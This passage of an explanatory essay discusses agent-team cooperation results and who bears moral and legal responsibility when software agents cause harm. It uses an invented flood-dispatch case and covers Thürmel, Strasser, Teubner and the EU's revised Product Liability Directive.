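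Newer models and better organisation have reduced these losses. In a May 2026 update with GPT-5.5, CooperBench (2026) reports a success rate of 51 percent for two equal partners, who this time could share code as they worked. A single agent reached 56 percent, and a team with a lead agent, a shared task list and a common scratchpad reached 61 percent. A lead isn't always necessary. *Relic* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 tasks, in which two organised peers succeeded on 28, a single agent on 26 and two ordinary peers on 13.

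Thürmel ranks ad hoc communication above structured communication. This ranking is a reasonable measure of what an agent can do, but a poor guide to how a team should work, since these agents cooperated best when designers gave their exchanges more structure. The team with a lead is also further from Bratman's modest sociality, because one member has authority over the result. All these teams consisted of programs, so the experiment doesn't test Khatua and colleagues' assumption that cooperation with people relies on the same abilities.

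The joint kind of commitment has not yet been tested. Khatua and colleagues count a commitment as broken when an agent fails to do what it promised, so an agent that kept every promise would do equally well whether it was bound to its partner or merely predictable. They recommend promises that the partner can check, for instance by having agents paste the exact interface they agreed on. Such checks would give the partner better reason to rely on the agent, but no claim against it if it changed course.

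## Who is responsible when people and machines act together?

Thürmel herself answered this question in one sentence of *The Participatory Turn* (2015). She wrote that nobody at the time delegated legal or moral responsibility to technical agents, but that scholars were already discussing the option, and she cited two books.

In her workshop paper, Thürmel reports that Samir Chopra and Laurence White hold that artificial agents could in principle qualify for legal personality, the status that lets a company own property and owe damages. They even expect such agents to obey the law better than people do, because programs are better at recognising and remembering rules. If a program does break the law, it can still mechanically weigh the threat of punishment against the benefits. Ugo Pagallo considers legal personhood and constitutional rights for robots only a long-term option. He also discusses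 at length how greedy people might use robots as accomplices in crime.

Thürmel doesn't choose between these positions. She uses them to compare how people and machines break rules, and she gives no rule for dividing responsibility there or in her two 2015 chapters. Any conclusion about this drawn from her scheme is therefore an inference.

Chopra and White's point about punishment has limited force because a fine can deter a program only if its designer made it seek a reward that the fine reduces. A designer who can do that could often write the legal rule into the program instead. Legal personality also wouldn't make a program morally responsible, since a company is a legal person and can owe damages without having a conscience.

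### An invented case

In an invented case, a woman calls an ambulance to Mill Lane during a flood. The region has two streets of that name, one in the north and one in the south. A software agent assigns the crews, and it has learned from earlier calls that "Mill Lane" usually means the northern one. The designer knew about duplicate street names and specified that the agent ask callers to confirm the district, but the rescue service switched the question off to save time.

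A human dispatcher has twenty seconds to override each assignment. She has been handling calls all night and lets this one through. On the way north, the crew suspects a mistake because the roads are dry, but their terminal only has options for "delayed" and "arrived". The ambulance reaches the right house forty minutes late, and the caller's husband suffers lasting harm.

| Party | What an analyst can find with Thürmel's scheme | What remains undecided |
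|---|---|---|
| Designer | The specification allowed the system to avoid the error, but limited the crew to scripted messages | Whether the designer should have prevented anyone from switching the question off |
| Operator (the rescue service) | The service used less than the system's full potential, by its own choice | Whether saving time for other callers justified the choice |
| Dispatcher | People can set goals and communicate freely, but at that moment she could only accept or reject | Whether she should have noticed the error in twenty seconds |
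| Program | It chose between alternatives and learned from experience, but had no model of what the caller meant | Whether any of this makes it a candidate for blame |

Thürmel's scheme is useful for finding where things could have gone differently. She distinguishes between a type and an individual at a given time, and an investigator who considered only what people in general can do would expect too much of the dispatcher. She also distinguishes between what a system could do and what it does. This leads the investigator back to the rescue service, which does not appear in a record of that night's messages.

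The scheme does not specify duties, however, so the investigator has to use the law, contracts or moral argument to establish what each party owed the caller. Even then, the scheme does not determine each party's share of responsibility, because it ranks capacities without measuring them.

### From degrees of agency to degrees of responsibility

Responsibility depends partly on what someone ought to have been able to do. Suppose the dispatcher had fallen asleep after drinking on duty. She would have been close to passive, much less active than the program, yet more to blame than before. It would therefore be a mistake to infer degrees of responsibility from degrees of agency and give the program a small part of the blame. Thürmel doesn't make this inference.

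Responsibility may also have a threshold. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) discuss people whose devices support their self-control, such as an athlete whose smartwatch warns of an anxiety attack. They note that the capacities behind moral agency vary in strength and scope, but that philosophers generally think responsible agency begins only at a certain level of maturity and control. If so, a program could rise several levels on Thürmel's scales and still have no responsibility.

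Degrees could still matter above the threshold. An exhausted dispatcher is usually less to blame than a rested one, and her time-stamped values may help to explain why. This is a reason to reduce her share of the blame, but it doesn't follow that the blame removed from her passes to the program.

### When no person seems to be responsible

In the original case, several people are to blame. Now suppose the service left the question on, the designer tested the system properly, and the agent still misplaced the call because of a learned pattern that nobody could have predicted. The dispatcher had no reason to doubt it. This is a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm but no person meets the usual conditions for being held responsible.

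Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, trace two conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge, to Aristotle. People who hand decisions to a learning system give up some of both. Treating these people as a group doesn't help much, because the group may lack the same knowledge and control that each member lacks.

Philosophers disagree about how serious this is. Champagne's (2025) short survey lists Søvik, who thinks people may blame autonomous robots even though robots can't feel, and Tigard, who denies that the problem exists. Königs accepts that there are gaps but doesn't think they are a problem. His position is easier to accept where the injured family gets compensation anyway, since compensation doesn't always depend on finding someone to blame.

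### Does the word "agent" hide the people?

Some philosophers think that calling machines agents makes such gaps look larger than they are. Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, list eight candidates for responsibility when a machine-learning system does harm: the system itself, its users, their managers, the organisation, the data scientists, the people who supplied the training data, the software engineers, and the developers of the underlying algorithms. One of their examples is a recruitment program at Amazon that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". They want to reserve "agent" for the people on this list.

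Fritz and colleagues criticize Luciano Floridi, Deborah Johnson and Peter-Paul Verbeek. Floridi calls some programs moral agents. He considers them accountable, in the sense that people may modify or delete them, but not responsible. They reply that engineers can repair a faulty program without calling it a moral agent, and that calling it one may excuse the responsible people too early. Verbeek holds that moral agency emerges from people and technology together. This view makes it hard to trace responsibility to anyone in particular. Fritz and colleagues have a similar worry about Latour, who wrote of a shooting that "responsibility for action must be shared among the various actants", meaning the person and the gun.

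Johnson's "triadic" account fares best. In it, a user delegates a goal to designers, who build an artefact that helps to achieve it. All three contribute to the action, but only people can be responsible. Fritz and colleagues accept most of this, but object mainly to Johnson's use of the word "agency" for things as well as people, which they find misleading.

They do not criticize Thürmel. She borrows Floridi's method, but on responsibility she is closer to Johnson, because she grades what machines can do and leaves responsibility with people. The objection to Johnson's vocabulary would therefore apply to her too, and slightly more strongly, because she also adopts Moor's classes of ethical agents. For example, a rescue service could say "The agent chose the wrong Mill Lane" to avoid mentioning the switched-off question.

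But solving this problem needn't mean banning the word "agent". An analyst who uses Thürmel's scheme as she intends has to look at the specification, and so at the people who wrote or changed it. Fritz and colleagues argue from concepts and examples, and experiments would be needed to show whether the word leads people to excuse designers.

### Can a designed machine be responsible?

One could also deny that the program can be responsible, however capable it becomes. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä granted for the sake of argument that engineers could build a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They argued that it still might not be responsible, because of how it acquired these capacities.

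They rely on an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life and values many other things more than work. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who give Beth Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and would defend her way of life equally well, but Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous. Beth's values are not authentically hers, since others imposed them on her and she can't get rid of them.

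Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is in Beth's position. It may learn a great deal by itself, but it needs some initial motivation to learn anything, such as a reward function, a formula for scoring outcomes whose score the robot tries to maximise. Engineers choose this function, the robot can't discard it, and it shapes everything the robot learns later. A robot could therefore reach the top of Thürmel's adaptivity scale and still be following somebody else's goal.

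The obvious objection is that people don't choose their genes or upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of influence matters, and that engineering is more like brainwashing than like growing up. But they also say that the source of a compelled value needn't be an agent, which makes it harder to exempt people, because evolution gave them some drives they can't shed. They present their argument as a diagnosis of a common intuition and don't claim to have settled the matter.

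Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, agreed that designed systems generally can't be responsible, but allowed that some kinds of design might produce autonomous agents. By 2025, in a reply to Hakli and Mäkelä in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, Gudmunsen had gone further, arguing that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility.

The reply draws on "design cases", imaginary cases in which an agent seems not to be responsible because somebody designed it. Philosophers of free will have answered these cases in several ways, and Gudmunsen argues that each answer allows a designed agent to be responsible. How much the designer must do depends on the answer. Someone who thinks that only present capacities matter can ignore the agent's origin, but someone who thinks that history matters will presumably want the agent to have had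 a real chance to revise its values.

The reply seems right that being designed doesn't rule out responsibility in principle. But that doesn't make the program in the flood case responsible, because it assigns ambulances and has no values to revise.

### Can a person and a machine share responsibility?

In the same 2015 volume as Thürmel's chapter, Christian Neuhäuser explored whether a program that can't be responsible alone could be responsible as part of a team. As Hakli and Mäkelä describe it, people and machines may form a hybrid agent that is responsible as a whole, and the machine would carry some of that responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä reject this, arguing that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partly responsible either.

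Strasser (2021), in *Distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions*, starts from the opposite assumption, that moral agency comes in degrees and that some machines have a minimal form of it. She then finds two kinds of criteria by which people and machines could share responsibility. One kind concerns how well each party can foresee what will happen in the interaction and how far each can intervene. The other comes from established social relationships, such as those between parents and children or teachers and pupils.

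For a child and an adult, both kinds of criteria usually give the same result. The adult foresees more and can do more, and society already expects parents to answer for their children. For people and machines, the results can differ. A machine may process more information and react faster, while the person can't predict what it will do, but society still assigns all the responsibility to people. Strasser imagines a driving lesson in which an assistance system replaces the instructor. She asks why the system should have no responsibility if a human instructor would have had the larger share.

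She limits the question to cases in which both the person and the machine can influence the outcome. A person who has full control is using a tool, and a person who can only start the machine isn't contributing enough to count as a partner. The dispatcher, with her twenty seconds, falls between these two cases, and by Strasser's interaction criteria her share of the responsibility should be small.

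It is less clear that the program should bear the rest of the responsibility. Strasser herself says that when someone using a tool is less responsible for the result, the tool doesn't take on the responsibility they lose. The program can take it on only if it is already a moral agent of some kind, which she assumes without trying to prove. In the flood case, the rescue service is also a better candidate than the program, because it decided on twenty seconds.

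Strasser considers a further objection, that nobody can punish machines because they can't suffer. She provisionally suggests liability insurance for artificial agents, which would at least cover the damage. This is a good answer to who compensates the family, but people or companies would have to pay the premiums, so insurance spreads the cost among them without making the machine responsible.

### Teubner's limited legal status

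Gunther Teubner, whom Thürmel cites on personification, thinks the law must recognise software agents to compensate people like this family. In *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* ("digital legal subjects?"), Teubner (2019) rejects the prevailing view among German private lawyers that existing law is sufficient. He proposes giving programs a partial legal status that matches their role as assistants, rather than full legal personality.

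Teubner's best example concerns contracts. If a German firm uses an employee to perform a contract and the employee breaches a duty, the firm is liable even if it did nothing wrong itself. If the firm uses an autonomous program instead, the prevailing view is that the program can't legally count as its assistant, so a firm that can show it made no mistake of its own owes nothing and the customer bears the loss. Teubner finds this unequal treatment indefensible. Under the partial legal status he proposes for programs, the program's wrong decision would count as an assistant's breach, and the firm would pay.

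Teubner counts a program as autonomous in his legal sense if it has to choose between alternatives, has to balance several criteria in choosing, and behaves in ways that a programmer can neither predict nor explain afterwards. He doesn't require consciousness or independent learning. Thürmel's threshold for acting, by contrast, depends on adaptation, so an unpredictable program that never learns might only behave, rather than act, by her standard and still qualify as autonomous by his. The difference is reasonable, because the customer's loss is the same whether or not the program learns.

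For harm outside contracts, many lawyers favour strict liability, which makes someone pay for the damage a dangerous thing causes even if they took care. Teubner objects that such rules deal with the lawful use of dangerous things, whereas the problem with a software agent is that it may decide wrongly. The existing rules also usually exclude purely financial losses, which a trading program can easily cause. Teubner wants operators to be liable for their agents' unlawful decisions.

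Teubner distinguishes this "autonomy risk" from two others that are closer to Thürmel's teams. When the contributions of people and programs are too entangled to separate, the law could treat the whole association as the actor and hold it liable. When many programs interact, there may be no identifiable actor. In the auction-based rescue system that Thürmel describes, for instance, a bad assignment could result from a dozen offers that are each sensible on their own. Teubner suggests that the law should then define a risk pool and make all its members liable. He is more tentative about both ideas and notes that nobody has tried the first.

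Fritz and colleagues fear that calling a program an agent will excuse people from responsibility. Under Teubner's proposal, recognising the program as an agent would instead make its operator liable. The program may not need legal status for this, because a legislature could make operators liable for a program's decisions as if an employee had made them. Teubner's argument is strongest within German law, where an assistant must have some legal capacity.

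### Who is liable in the European Union

EU law gives software agents no legal status of their own, so in December 2026 liability still falls on people and organisations. Lawyers have long disputed whether the 1985 Product Liability Directive, which sets the rules on defective products, covers software that comes without a physical product. Its replacement, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, will apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The old rules will continue to apply to earlier products.

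The revised directive expressly covers software, and its recitals mention AI systems. The developer counts as the manufacturer and is liable for harm caused by a defect, even without proof of fault. Software is defective if it lacks the safety that people may expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning. A court can presume that the software was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that it is likely. Importers and some other businesses may also be liable, as may anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control.

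The directive still leaves gaps. It covers death, injury, and certain damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss, so an investor ruined by a bidding agent would have to rely on other law. Manufacturers can usually escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. A wrong decision also isn't automatically a defect, which is close to Teubner's complaint.

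The directive also doesn't make operators liable merely for using a product. Their liability depends mainly on national law, which often requires fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

If the rescue system in the invented case had entered service after 9 December 2026, the injured husband could claim against its developer, provided a court found the software defective. The developer couldn't reduce his compensation by pointing out that the rescue service had switched off the question, though it might recover part of the money from the service under national law. If the court found no defect, he would have to claim against the service or the dispatcher under national rules, and in either case he could not sue the program itself.
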